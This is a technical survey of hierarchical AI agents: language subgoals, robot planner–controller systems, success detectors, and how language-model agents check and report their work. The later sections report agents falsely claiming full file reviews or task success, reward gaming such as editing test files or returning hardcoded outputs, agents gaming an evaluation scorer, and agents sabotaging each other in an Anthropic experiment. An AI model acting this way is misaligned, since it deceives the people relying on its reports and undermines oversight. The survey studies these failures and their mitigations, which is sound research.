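When "red" appeared in an unfamiliar position, the worker given sentences kept about 40% of its performance, compared with about 10% for the worker given compressed sentences. Both had received the same information, so the first worker apparently did better because it could take its instructions apart into reusable pieces. Even so, it lost about 60% of its performance when one familiar word moved, which is far from how people use language.

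The manager chose from a list of 80 instructions and gave the worker five steps to carry out each one, whether or not that was enough. The manager received a reward of −10 at every step until the whole arrangement was right. It learned to satisfy ten relations among five balls, to order the balls by colour and to gather four of them around a fifth. All three tasks used the same worker. An undivided agent solved two of the tasks, while HIRO and the option-critic, a method that learns its own options from the task reward, solved none.

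These baselines had less help. The option-critic did not use the language program, and HIRO's subgoals were target coordinates for all five balls. Jiang and colleagues suspect that HIRO failed because rewards were rare, and they acknowledge that such methods are hard to compare fairly. They ran each method only three times.

In this experiment, the words mainly helped the worker. The manager treated its 80 sentences as separate options and made no use of the structure of language. It could have sent a number to a lookup table that passed the matching sentence to the worker. In a further test, the manager instead chose points in a learned space of sentences, and it did about as well as with a fixed list.

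The language subgoals also had drawbacks. Training the worker took about two days when it received the objects' positions and six days when it received images. The main bottleneck was the program that produced and checked the sentences. That program needed a complete list of the objects and worked only for this world. On a real table, a vision model would have to answer the questions from camera images.

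### Instructions that people demonstrate

Ahuja and colleagues had no program to check sentences. They collected data from pairs of people in a simulated 3D world. One person, the "Setter", watched and typed instructions, while the other, the "Solver", controlled a figure and carried them out. The aim was to reach a golden apple behind a gate, which opened when the figure placed an object of the right colour on a sensor. The hard versions had several objects, and the figure first had to look around to find out which one it needed.

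The worker learned to imitate the Solver's movements, given the Setter's sentences. It received no rewards or verdicts. Ahuja and colleagues then froze it and trained a manager to send it a new sentence every eight steps. Only the manager got a reward from the world, and it also learned to imitate the Setter. Training minimised

$$L = w_{\text{imitate}}\, L_{\text{imitate}} + w_{\text{reward}}\, L_{\text{reward}}$$

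where the first term is smaller when the manager's sentences resemble the Setter's, the second is smaller when they lead to more reward, and the weights set the balance.

Freezing the worker also fixed the meaning of the sentences, whereas the meanings of codes in a learned goal space can drift. The manager had to use "drop it" the way the worker had learned it from people, so the two could not develop a private code.

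The manager learned none of the four tasks in the time available when it was trained with only the imitation term or only the reward term. The hard tasks needed comparable weight on both. Imitation probably kept the manager to sensible sentences, while the reward taught it which of them worked with this particular worker. The manager used "drop it" more often on the hard tasks, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it may have been correcting the worker's mistakes. A manager that can see the scene can evidently correct some failures without a report or a formal judgment of success.

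An agent without layers, trained on the same data with a similar network, learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones, even though it also learned to predict the Setter's sentences as an extra exercise. So in this world, learning to produce the right words did not work as well as using them as orders.

### Robots whose planners write text

Most current planners for such robots are *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and write text. The controller is often a *vision-language-action model*, a similar network trained further to produce movements. Three robot systems from 2025 connect the planner and controller with ordinary text. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) and *π0.5* (2025) each describe one from the company Physical Intelligence, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one from Google DeepMind.

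| | Hi Robot | π0.5 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Two models | One model in two roles | Two models |
| Typical message | "pick up one piece of lettuce" | "pick up the plate" | "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" |
| When the planner moves on | After one second, or when the user speaks | When it predicts a new subtask from the current images | When it detects that the step has succeeded |
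| Controller's success test | None | None separate from the choice of subtask | Informal, in its written thoughts |

To train Hi Robot's controller, the researchers recorded people steering robots by remote control and divided the recordings into short, labeled skills, most lasting one to three seconds. The controller learned to reproduce the movements that went with each label. To train the planner, the researchers gave another vision-language model an image and a label such as "pick up KitKat", and it generated a request that could have led to that label, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" The planner then learned to produce the label from the request and the image.

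Hi Robot's controller never reports success or failure. If the gripper misses the fork, the planner can detect this only from the next camera images, and can then resend the command. Shi and colleagues considered detecting when a command was complete, but found that having the planner choose a command every second worked well. The fixed schedule also keeps the robot from getting stuck when it misjudges whether a command is complete.

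Stanford CS 224R points out that training the two levels is circular. The worker should practise on the orders its manager will give, and the manager should practise with the worker it will command, but at the start neither has been trained. The course recommends training them separately at first, then adapting at least one to the other's weaknesses. Ahuja and colleagues adapted the manager by rewarding it for the results it got with its frozen worker. In Hi Robot, the planner and controller learn about each other's abilities only through the training examples, and Shi and colleagues suggest making the planner more aware of how well the controller carries out each command.

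Hi Robot was tested on clearing a table, making sandwiches and picking groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. A person who didn't know which method was running scored the commands given to the robot and its progress. Hi Robot's commands matched the user's wishes over 40% more often, on average, than those of GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI that used the same controller. GPT-4o sometimes lost track of the scene and once gave the robot the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

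Because the message is text, a person can also take the planner's place. When an expert typed the commands, the controller made almost no mistakes carrying them out, so most of the system's failures came from the planner's choices. This test is much harder when the levels exchange internal numbers.

Shi and colleagues also trained a controller without a planner on the same data, including the invented requests. It did worse than the layered system and often cleared everything from the table when the user had asked it to remove only some items. When trained without the invented requests, the layered system recognised objects well but ignored restrictions such as an allergy to pickles, so the text channel was of little use until the planner had learned what people mean by their requests.

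In π0.5, a single network plays both parts. Given the robot's observations $o$ and the whole task $\ell$, such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a subtask $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up pillow". It then generates the movements $a$ from the subtask:

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

The first factor on the right doesn't contain $\ell$, so the movements depend on the task only through the subtask. This resembles Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, although here the manager and worker share one network. If the subtask is "pick up the fork" and the task instruction was to touch only clean cutlery, the text of the subtask must include that restriction or the controller won't receive it.

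The network produces movements in chunks of 50 actions and sends the robot 50 commands a second, so it doesn't have to write new text before each command. It learned both planning and control mainly by imitation. Annotators labelled the subtasks in recordings of robots at work. Experts also steered a robot through household jobs by choosing one text command after another, which an already trained controller carried out. These sessions made up about 11% of the planner's examples from mobile robots, but performance fell significantly without them. They probably taught the planner which commands this controller could follow.

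*π0.5* compares several planners, all using the same controller, on four household tasks with about ten trials per task. The full system did best, better even than an expert who chose the commands. GPT-4, which chose from a list of common commands without any training on robot data, did worst.

The second-best model had learned to predict subtasks in training but wrote none during the task. It received the instruction "clean the bedroom" and produced movements directly. A version that had never trained on subtasks did significantly worse. Much of the benefit of the text level therefore came from learning to predict subtasks, and a smaller part from writing them down during the task.

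This differs from the results from the apple world and Hi Robot. In the apple world, learning to predict the instructions did not rescue the undivided agent, and in Hi Robot, the version without a planner did clearly worse. The tasks may explain part of the difference. π0.5 received simple requests such as "place the dishes in the sink", while Hi Robot's users made complicated requests and changed their minds halfway through. The apple world required the agent to look for information before acting. The undivided agents also learned different things. Hi Robot's, for instance, trained on the users' requests but not on writing the subtasks. Text during the task seems to matter more when the right next step depends on a request or a scene that keeps changing, but no experiment has varied only this.

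Gemini Robotics 1.5 has a planner that checks whether each step has succeeded before it sends the next one to the controller. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the weather and sends "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The controller can then write itself smaller steps that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes single motions, such as moving the gripper to the left.

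These notes can contain an informal success test. In one recording, the controller's next step changes from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in a bag once the ball is in the robot's hand. The word "success" does not appear in the notes, but the change would be a mistake if the hand were empty. The planner's check and the controller's notes are separate judgements, so they can conflict.

When the developers switched the notes off, the robot made considerably less progress on tasks with several steps. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* attributes the benefit of the notes to splitting a hard translation into two easier ones. The model already handles images and words well from its earlier training, so it can turn "sort the clothes" into a description of a simple motion, which is easier to convert into motor commands. If this explanation is right, a controller can benefit from language even when no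 other part reads what it writes.

### Robots whose planners send numbers

Other robots have a similar slow planner and fast controller but pass information between them as a learned vector, a list of numbers that the network develops in training. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model of this kind that the chip company NVIDIA built for humanoid robots. A vision-language model processes the camera image and the user's instruction, and a second network generates the movements by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step. The vision-language model has 1.34 billion of the released version's 2.2 billion parameters. Helix, from the robotics company Figure, also passes a learned vector between its levels.

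The user still gives GR00T N1 an instruction in words, but the robot's parts don't have to use words to pass goals to each other. A vector could give the fork's position more exactly than "near the edge of the table", and the planner doesn't have to spend time composing a sentence. However, an operator can't read the vector or replace it with a correction, and nobody can write a success test for it without first finding out what its numbers represent.

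It isn't obvious that the vector in GR00T N1 is a subgoal, because the model combines the two modules in one learning framework. Stanford CS 224R lists GR00T N1 and Helix as examples of hierarchy in robots, but by the lecture's own argument about training both levels together, GR00T N1 may be closer to one policy with a slow half and a fast half than to a manager and a worker. The controller can learn by imitation without any test of whether it achieved a goal encoded in the vector.

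*GR00T N1* reports better results in simulation than earlier imitation-learning systems. Those systems differ from GR00T N1 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether a vector works better than text.

### When several results fit the sentence

Many arrangements satisfy the subgoal "Put the fork by the plate". Suppose the success test accepts a fork anywhere in a ring 15 to 20 cm from the plate's centre. "To the left of the plate", with a tolerance of 45 degrees on either side, would accept only a quarter of that ring. If the manager sends the first subgoal when the larger task needs the fork on the left, three quarters of the positions that pass the test are wrong for that task.

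A worker that gets a reward of 1 for putting the fork anywhere in the ring will tend to choose the easiest place. If the fork starts on the right, it will probably stay there, much as the robot in the two-room maze took the nearest door. A worker that learned by imitation will copy what people did after similar sentences. If nine out of ten people put the fork on the left, the worker usually will too, although the sentence doesn't mention a side.

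If half of them chose the left and half the right, a controller that predicted the average movement would aim for the middle of the plate. Hi Robot and π0.5 generate movements with flow matching, a method that gradually turns random numbers into a movement and can represent two separate options. Their controllers can therefore move to either side, but the manager's choice is still missing from the message.

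The planner can often add what is missing before it sends the order. When a user tells Hi Robot "that's not trash", the planner works out from the camera images what "that" refers to, and the robot puts the bowl back down. But a vague order also has advantages. If a glass stands to the left of the plate, a worker told "by the plate" can use the right side without asking for a new subgoal.

A picture of the desired result would remove the doubt about the side. In some systems that Stanford CS 224R describes, an image-editing model draws the scene as it should look after the next step, and the controller tries to reproduce it. The planner can then learn from videos without text labels. However, the picture also fixes details that the sentence left out, such as the angle of the fork and every fold of the napkin, so the controller has to work out which ones matter.

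Two parts can also use the same words but judge success by different tests. Suppose the planner counts a fork as "by the plate" only within 5 cm of the rim, while the controller learned from people who usually left a 10 cm gap. The controller puts the fork down at 10 cm and stops. A planner that waits for success repeats the command, but however often it does so, the controller won't move the fork because it has already met its own standard. The planner could write "within 5 cm of the rim", but this works only if the controller has learned what 5 cm looks like.

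## Who decides whether a subgoal was met

If the controller counts a fork 10 cm from the plate as placed and the planner doesn't, the system needs a rule for deciding whether the subgoal was met. The decision can come from the controller, the planner, a check built into the environment or a separate judge. Each relies on different evidence and tends to make different mistakes.

### Four sources of a verdict

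| Source | Must observe | Must understand | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Its own sensor readings | The subgoal, in a form it can compare with those readings | Little beyond the attempt itself | Repeats in the check the mistake it made in the attempt |
| Manager | The result, in as much detail as its order | Its own order | A look at every result | Misses details outside its view |
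| Built-in check | The facts named in its rule | Nothing, because a designer turned the subgoal into a rule | Design work for each kind of subgoal | Applies the wrong rule exactly |
| Separate judge | A recording or report of the attempt | The subgoal as written | A further model to train or run | Goes by appearances, or fails on unfamiliar scenes |

Suppose the arm puts the fork down and a napkin slides over it. The pressure sensors in the fingers register the release, so the worker counts the fork as placed. The planner's camera shows no fork, so the planner repeats the order. In a simulator, a built-in check reads the fork's coordinates and marks the attempt as successful. A judge that receives the whole video can see the napkin cover the fork, which the last image alone doesn't show.

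The worker usually has the most detailed evidence, but if it misidentified a knife as a fork when picking it up, it will probably repeat the mistake when it checks the result. The manager's advantage is that it can judge the result by the subgoal's purpose. If the fork had to be moved only to make room for the plate, the manager can accept any free spot.

A built-in check, such as a game's score or a program's test suite, always gives the same result for the same outcome. In a simulator, it can read the simulator's state directly, but in the physical world it depends on event detectors, as a reward machine does.

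One judge can serve many workers and won't necessarily miss the same things they do. But if it receives only the instruction and a recording, it has to guess what "by the plate" means for this meal. A judge can also score something other than completion. In LEAD-RL, a method for language-model agents, it scores the worker's contribution to the whole task.

### How a detector learns to recognise success

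When nobody can write code to check whether a subgoal was met, a program can learn to check it from examples. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues did this in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), using a grid world where an agent moves coloured blocks. Their detector $D$ takes an instruction $c$ and a picture of the state $s$, and outputs the probability that the state satisfies the instruction. The agent gets a reward of 1 when this probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

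The detector's positive examples are instructions paired with pictures $g$ of finished arrangements. Its negative examples are states that the agent reached while trying to follow an instruction. Training minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\log D(c,g)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log\big(1-D(c,s)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term falls when the detector gives finished arrangements a high probability, and the second falls when it gives the agent's states a low one.

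Using the agent's states as negative examples causes trouble once the agent becomes competent, because many of them are then real successes. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked these states by the detector's score and discarded the highest-scoring ones as possible successes. The best version discarded the top 75% of states. Without this step, the detector got worse as the agent improved.

With it, the detector's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. Its false positive rate was 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, and its false negative rate was always below 3%. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the early false positives helped the agent, which learned faster than a similar agent trained on the true reward. The agent eventually succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for an agent that had the true reward and the extra task of predicting it.

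The detector remained useful after the agent's skills became less reliable. When the researchers made the red squares immovable, success on instructions about them fell from 98% to 52%. Further practice with the old detector, which was kept frozen, raised it to 69.3%. The detector could still judge success because finished arrangements looked the same, even though the agent had to build them differently.

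The agent reached 60% with 8,000 examples, and the best results needed more than 100,000. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) reduced the dependence on a single world by starting from Flamingo, a model already trained on images and text from the web. They had the model judge each attempt by answering a question about a short video clip, such as whether the agent had placed the cactus to the left of the sofa. People had marked when each attempt succeeded, and these labels provided the correct answers for further training.

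They compared this model with detectors that other teams had designed for each setting. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes the detector accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The gear results are ranges over three gear sizes.

| Test | Purpose-built detector | Flamingo after training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated house, new attempts | 80.6% | 83.4% |
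| Simulated house, new tasks and agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Real arm inserting gears, usual camera | 98.0–99.1% | 94.4–96.0% |
| Real arm inserting gears, new camera | 50.9–78.0% | 89.7–91.0% |
| Real arm removing gears, usual camera | 97.3–98.7% | 82.1–87.2% |
| Real arm removing gears, new camera | 53.8–85.8% | 75.9–79.4% |

On the gear tasks, the specialised detectors did better than Flamingo with the usual camera, but Flamingo did better on five of the six tasks with the new camera. Neither did well on new tasks in the simulated house, where people scored only about 88% because they disagreed about what counted as success.

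Du and colleagues then used the Flamingo detector to filter demonstrations, and a robot imitated only those the detector accepted. The resulting policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials. On a harder version of one task, a policy trained this way succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 33% for one trained with the more accurate specialised detector. This single comparison suggests that a moderately accurate detector can be good enough for selecting training data.

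### Robot reward models of 2025 and 2026

Developers now use vision-language models to reward robots, filter their data, compare policies and decide when to retry. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models as failure detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. The test included none of the largest models of 2026, so newer models may do better.

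Accuracy depended mainly on what the detector had to see. When an object had clearly moved or failed to move, the best models were nearly always right. In assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully seated, none scored above 0.60.

Five of the detectors were trained specifically to spot robot failures, and all five scored below the general models they were based on, though two were only slightly lower. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

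*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar robots. RoboJev, a judge trained on 52,598 recorded attempts, reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by the same model of robot. For other laboratories and robots, Chen gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890, while the model it was built from reached 0.900 without the extra training.

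A model may not need special training to judge success well on a single collection of attempts. *TOPReward* (2026) derives a success score from the probabilities that an ordinary vision-language model gives to its possible answers. On 279 attempts, it reached an AUROC of 0.965, against 0.930 for Robometer-4B, a trained reward model. A high AUROC means that the scores usually rank successful attempts above failed ones, but someone still has to choose the cutoff for success.

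Some reward models give grades instead of a yes or no. *RoboReward* (2026) describes one that rates attempts from 1 to 5 and is off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5. It also reports errors by another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that missed a drawer handle and left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to an arm that opened it. Gemini also gave 5 out of 5 for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

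Judges differ in whether they more often accept failures or reject successes. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by real robots. GPT-5 accepted 5 of the failures and rejected 17 of the successes. Navasardyan and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, which often noted a doubt, such as whether a toy was in a drawer or just in front of it, and then answered "success". This is an impression, because they read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol. A designer has to measure which error is more common for the judge in use.

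Better evidence helps somewhat. When Gemini 3 Flash first marked the part of the image needed to settle the question and then judged only that part, its mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues used only images, although some of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might show whether a peg had made contact.

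### What wrong verdicts do

Suppose a worker succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the detector is wrong 10% of the time about successes and 10% of the time about failures. In 100 attempts, the average result is:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The detector reports 26 successes, but only 18 (69%) are real. The other 8 are false alarms, as were many of the coffee sensor's reports, because failures far outnumber successes.

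A manager that needs five steps in a row will repeat each one until the detector accepts it. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five accepted steps actually succeeded is $0.69^5 \approx 0.16$. About five runs in six will contain at least one false success, and the later steps will build on it.

With a worker that succeeds 80% of the time, the same detector accepts 74 attempts in 100, and 72 of those (97%) are real successes. All five steps are then real successes about 87% of the time. The detector's acceptances are therefore least reliable early in training, when the worker has little else to learn from. For the worker that succeeds 20% of the time, the GPT-5 judge from *OSCAR* would accept about 21 attempts in 100, and about 62% of those would be real successes.

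Random errors do less harm to learning than to a chain of steps. If a detector is wrong 10% of the time, a real success still gets a higher average reward (0.9) than a failure (0.1), so the worker mostly just needs more attempts. Errors that consistently reward the same kind of failure are more dangerous, such as when a *fork* detector accepts a knife held in a certain way.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If the manager accepts a step only when two independent detectors both do, 17 attempts in 100 pass, and 95% of those are real successes. But the manager also rejects nearly 4 of the 20 real successes. Real detectors aren't independent, and in *FailBench* a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost.

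### Language models that check their own work

An agent that writes code or works with files usually decides for itself when it has finished. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They identified the first complete solution in each run, repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the task's official test to compare its result with the agent's own check.

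The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, it was correct 92.7% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed, 51.5% were correct, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

Even so, the work after the first solution, most of it checking and repair, raised the average success rate by 25.4 percentage points, so unreliable checks are evidently much better than none. Training can improve them. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair a weaker model's first solutions, then trained the weaker model on these continuations. This raised success rates on the same benchmark by 10 to 17 points. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that small models check their own answers much more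 accurately after being explicitly trained to do so.

An agent can also claim to have done work it never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one distinctive line of it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those runs, it claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

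Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review improved coverage, but most reports that were still incomplete remained misleading. The researchers designed the five tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates may be lower for ordinary work.

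Agents may be overconfident because the feedback they get while working doesn't show whether they met the goal. In the business software described in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a malformed command produced an error message, but a valid command that broke company policy did not. The agent almost always reported success, and only a separate test of the outcome revealed its mistakes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that three coding agents that succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks all overestimated their chances of success, even when they reviewed the finished work.

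### Preference for one's own answers

Using a second copy of the same model as the judge may not solve the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were. At these ratios, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

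Such a judge can miss its own errors even if it doesn't recognise the writing as its own. If a model misreads a shadow in an image when it answers a question, it will probably misread it again when it checks the answer. In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting errors in its own work.

Models favour their own answers less consistently when the judgement is a matter of taste. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90% on one dataset. Some of what looks like favouritism may be ordinary error, because a judge is more likely to be wrong about questions it couldn't answer itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for an equally able model's wrong answers.

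*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a task with no correct answer. The judges no longer preferred their own selections when they had no information about authorship, but they scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true. A manager can easily remove such labels, but that won't help with mistakes the worker and judge share.

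### A second model or an executable test

The gain from using a different judge is uncertain. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model, then compared reviewers. Reviewing in a new session, without the conversation that had produced the work, was not significantly better than reviewing in the same session. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a review by Claude in a new session.

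One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The evidence is also weak because Song could not fully verify the records of the Claude reviews and had to exclude one set.

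Judges also make errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that in some verdicts the judge treated partial work as complete, while in others it added requirements that nobody had set. Suppose the subgoal is to put a fork on a particular side of a plate, at any angle. A judge making the first error might accept a fork on the wrong side, and one making the second might reject a fork because it wasn't straight.

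A judge that reads only an agent's words is especially easy to mislead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the database state in customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed retail cases. Five language models, all from 2025 or earlier, had to tell these false successes from real ones, and none scored an AUROC above 0.65. They tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple program that counted words and phrases, trained on labelled cases from the same benchmark, reached 0.83.

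In telephone support, only 3% of the failures came with a false claim. The rate might be lower because a simulated customer could check the result independently, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

All of these comparisons depend on an executable test or a record that the agent didn't write. For subgoals such as "the refund is in the database", a manager can use the same kind of test instead of a judge and so avoid the judge's errors. No such test exists for "the summary is fair to both sides", so a judge may be the best option there.

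### Reward gaming

The errors so far have come from a detector judging ordinary attempts. A worker that learns from the detector's verdicts will also search for attempts that pass. This can lead to *reward gaming*, which means scoring well on a success test without doing what the test's designer wanted to measure.

Suppose the arm controller can put the fork down correctly 60% of the time, and the detector wrongly rejects 10% of correct placements and wrongly accepts 10% of failed ones. Honest attempts then pass $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of the time. But the detector also accepts 80% of attempts in which the gripper holds the fork above the right spot without putting it down. Hovering passes more often than trying to place the fork, so the controller will learn to hover. The designer may have measured the 10% error rate on attempts that included no hovering.

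A worker can also interfere with the evidence or the test. A robot arm can block the camera, and a coding agent can edit the test file or write a program that returns the expected outputs without computing them. If the judge reads only the final report, the worker can raise its score as much by writing a more convincing report as by doing better work.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training of this kind contributes to false claims of completion, though they didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false statements about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Another possible cause is that doing the work and reporting it always went together in training, so the model never had to learn the difference. Smyth and colleagues also describe OpenAI agents that tried to game the scorer of an evaluation, citing *Brief independent investigation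 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The usual solution is to keep the test out of the worker's control. For a coding agent, this means running the official test in a separate environment, with files the agent can't edit and cases it hasn't seen. Luo and colleagues did this when they replayed each solution in a fresh environment. For a robot arm, it might mean using a camera the arm can't touch or cover and a log the controller can't write to.

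This prevents tampering, but the worker still has to change the part of the world that the test measures. A hovering fork can still look like a placed one in the image from a protected camera. And if the worker receives a verdict after every attempt, it can learn what passes by trial and error without seeing the test.

A detector can keep learning from the worker's latest attempts, as Bahdanau and colleagues' detector did, so that new ways of fooling it become negative examples. But their method discards the highest-scoring states because they may be successes, so it would also discard a very convincing failure.

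A person can also check a few accepted attempts by hand. If 31% of acceptances are false, as in the earlier calculation, ten random checks have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false success. These checks are most useful if their results don't affect the worker's reward, because the worker then can't learn to pass them.

A designer can show a worker the rule for judging its success and still protect the test. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the worker its reward machine, the rule that determines its rewards, so that it could learn from steps that had earned nothing. A designer can give the worker a copy of the rule for practice and run the official copy elsewhere, on sensors that the worker doesn't control.

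## Briefs, reports and rewards among language-model agents

A robot's planner can look at the table to check on the fork, but a language-model manager often has only what its workers write. Usually, a *main agent* writes a *brief* for each piece of work and gives it to a *subagent* as its task. The subagent works in a separate *context* (the text a model has available while it writes) and sends back a *report*. The subagent's searches, notes and failed attempts don't reach the main agent.

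Delegating to subagents keeps the main agent's context short. In a long investigation, old search results and abandoned guesses pile up next to the useful evidence, and *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats delegation as a way to control what the main agent has to keep in its context. Several subagents can also work at once. But the main agent has to judge each result largely from the subagent's own account of it.

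Wu and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a cricket puzzle. The task was to find the number of extras (runs not scored with the bat) in a match identified only by clues. For example, the match took place between 1980 and 1990, one player got out in a rare way for which the bowler gets no credit, three got out without scoring, and three were run out. The main agent found five matches that might fit and gave each one to a subagent with the same checklist. Four subagents ruled out their matches. The fifth reported 20 extras in one innings and 14 in the other, and the main agent checked that scorecard itself before it answered 34. A mistake in the other four reports would have been harder to catch, because the main agent rechecked only the fifth match.

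### What a brief has to contain

A subagent can't read the conversation that led to its brief, so the brief has to contain whatever the subagent needs from it. In Wu and colleagues' system, that means a limited objective, the relevant evidence and the constraints that are still open. A fixed form for the answer and a rule for stopping are also useful. For one of the cricket matches, a complete brief might look like this:

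| Part | Example | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether the match in Karachi on 20 November 1987 fits the clues | The subagent tries to solve the whole puzzle |
| Known evidence | Rameez Raja was out for obstructing the field | The subagent repeats a search |
| Limits | Check this match only | Two subagents check the same match |
| Form of the answer | Numbers of run-outs, extras and players out without scoring, with sources | The main agent can't compare the five reports |
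| When to stop | After finding a full scorecard, or after 20 searches | The subagent searches for too long or gives up too early |

Briefs for programming also need to include a way to test the work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) instructed a main agent to tell each subagent which files it owned, which behaviour to reproduce and how to verify it. Each subagent had to test its own piece before returning it, and no two subagents could write to the same file.

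This precision helps because, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together more efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs than as long-lived colleagues with goals of their own. Agents may also take an instruction too literally. If told "Buy me new shoes", a person would know to ask about the size and budget, but an agent might not.

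Researchers who train such systems have given less attention to stopping rules. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop. Designers can instead set a limit by hand. The team behind the model Kimi K2.5 allowed the main agent 15 steps and each subagent 100 in tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches.

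The report can have a fixed form too. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaManager, a system in which every result comes with a status: the call succeeded, had the wrong format, failed while running, or ran out of time. The main agent can then correct the format or try another subagent. But "succeeded" means only that the call ran without an error, and the answer may still be wrong.

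Wu and colleagues also check the content of each report. A verifier compares it with its brief and its evidence, and sends it back if something is missing. Another verifier checks the final answer. Both verifiers are the same model as the agents, with different instructions, so they may overlook the same things the agents do.

### Failures of briefs and checks

Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents build an interpreter, a program that runs code, for the language Lua. The main agent kept the core and gave the nine standard libraries to subagents, one each. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed. Of these, 69 required the libraries to call back into the core's record of which functions were running. No agent had the job of building that connection, and none did. There was only one run of each kind, but the result shows how the whole program can fail even when every subagent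 carries out its brief.

Briefs can also contradict each other. Anthropic told three agents to port the same program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. The newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents had no main agent above them. A careless main agent could cause the same conflict, though it could also end it.

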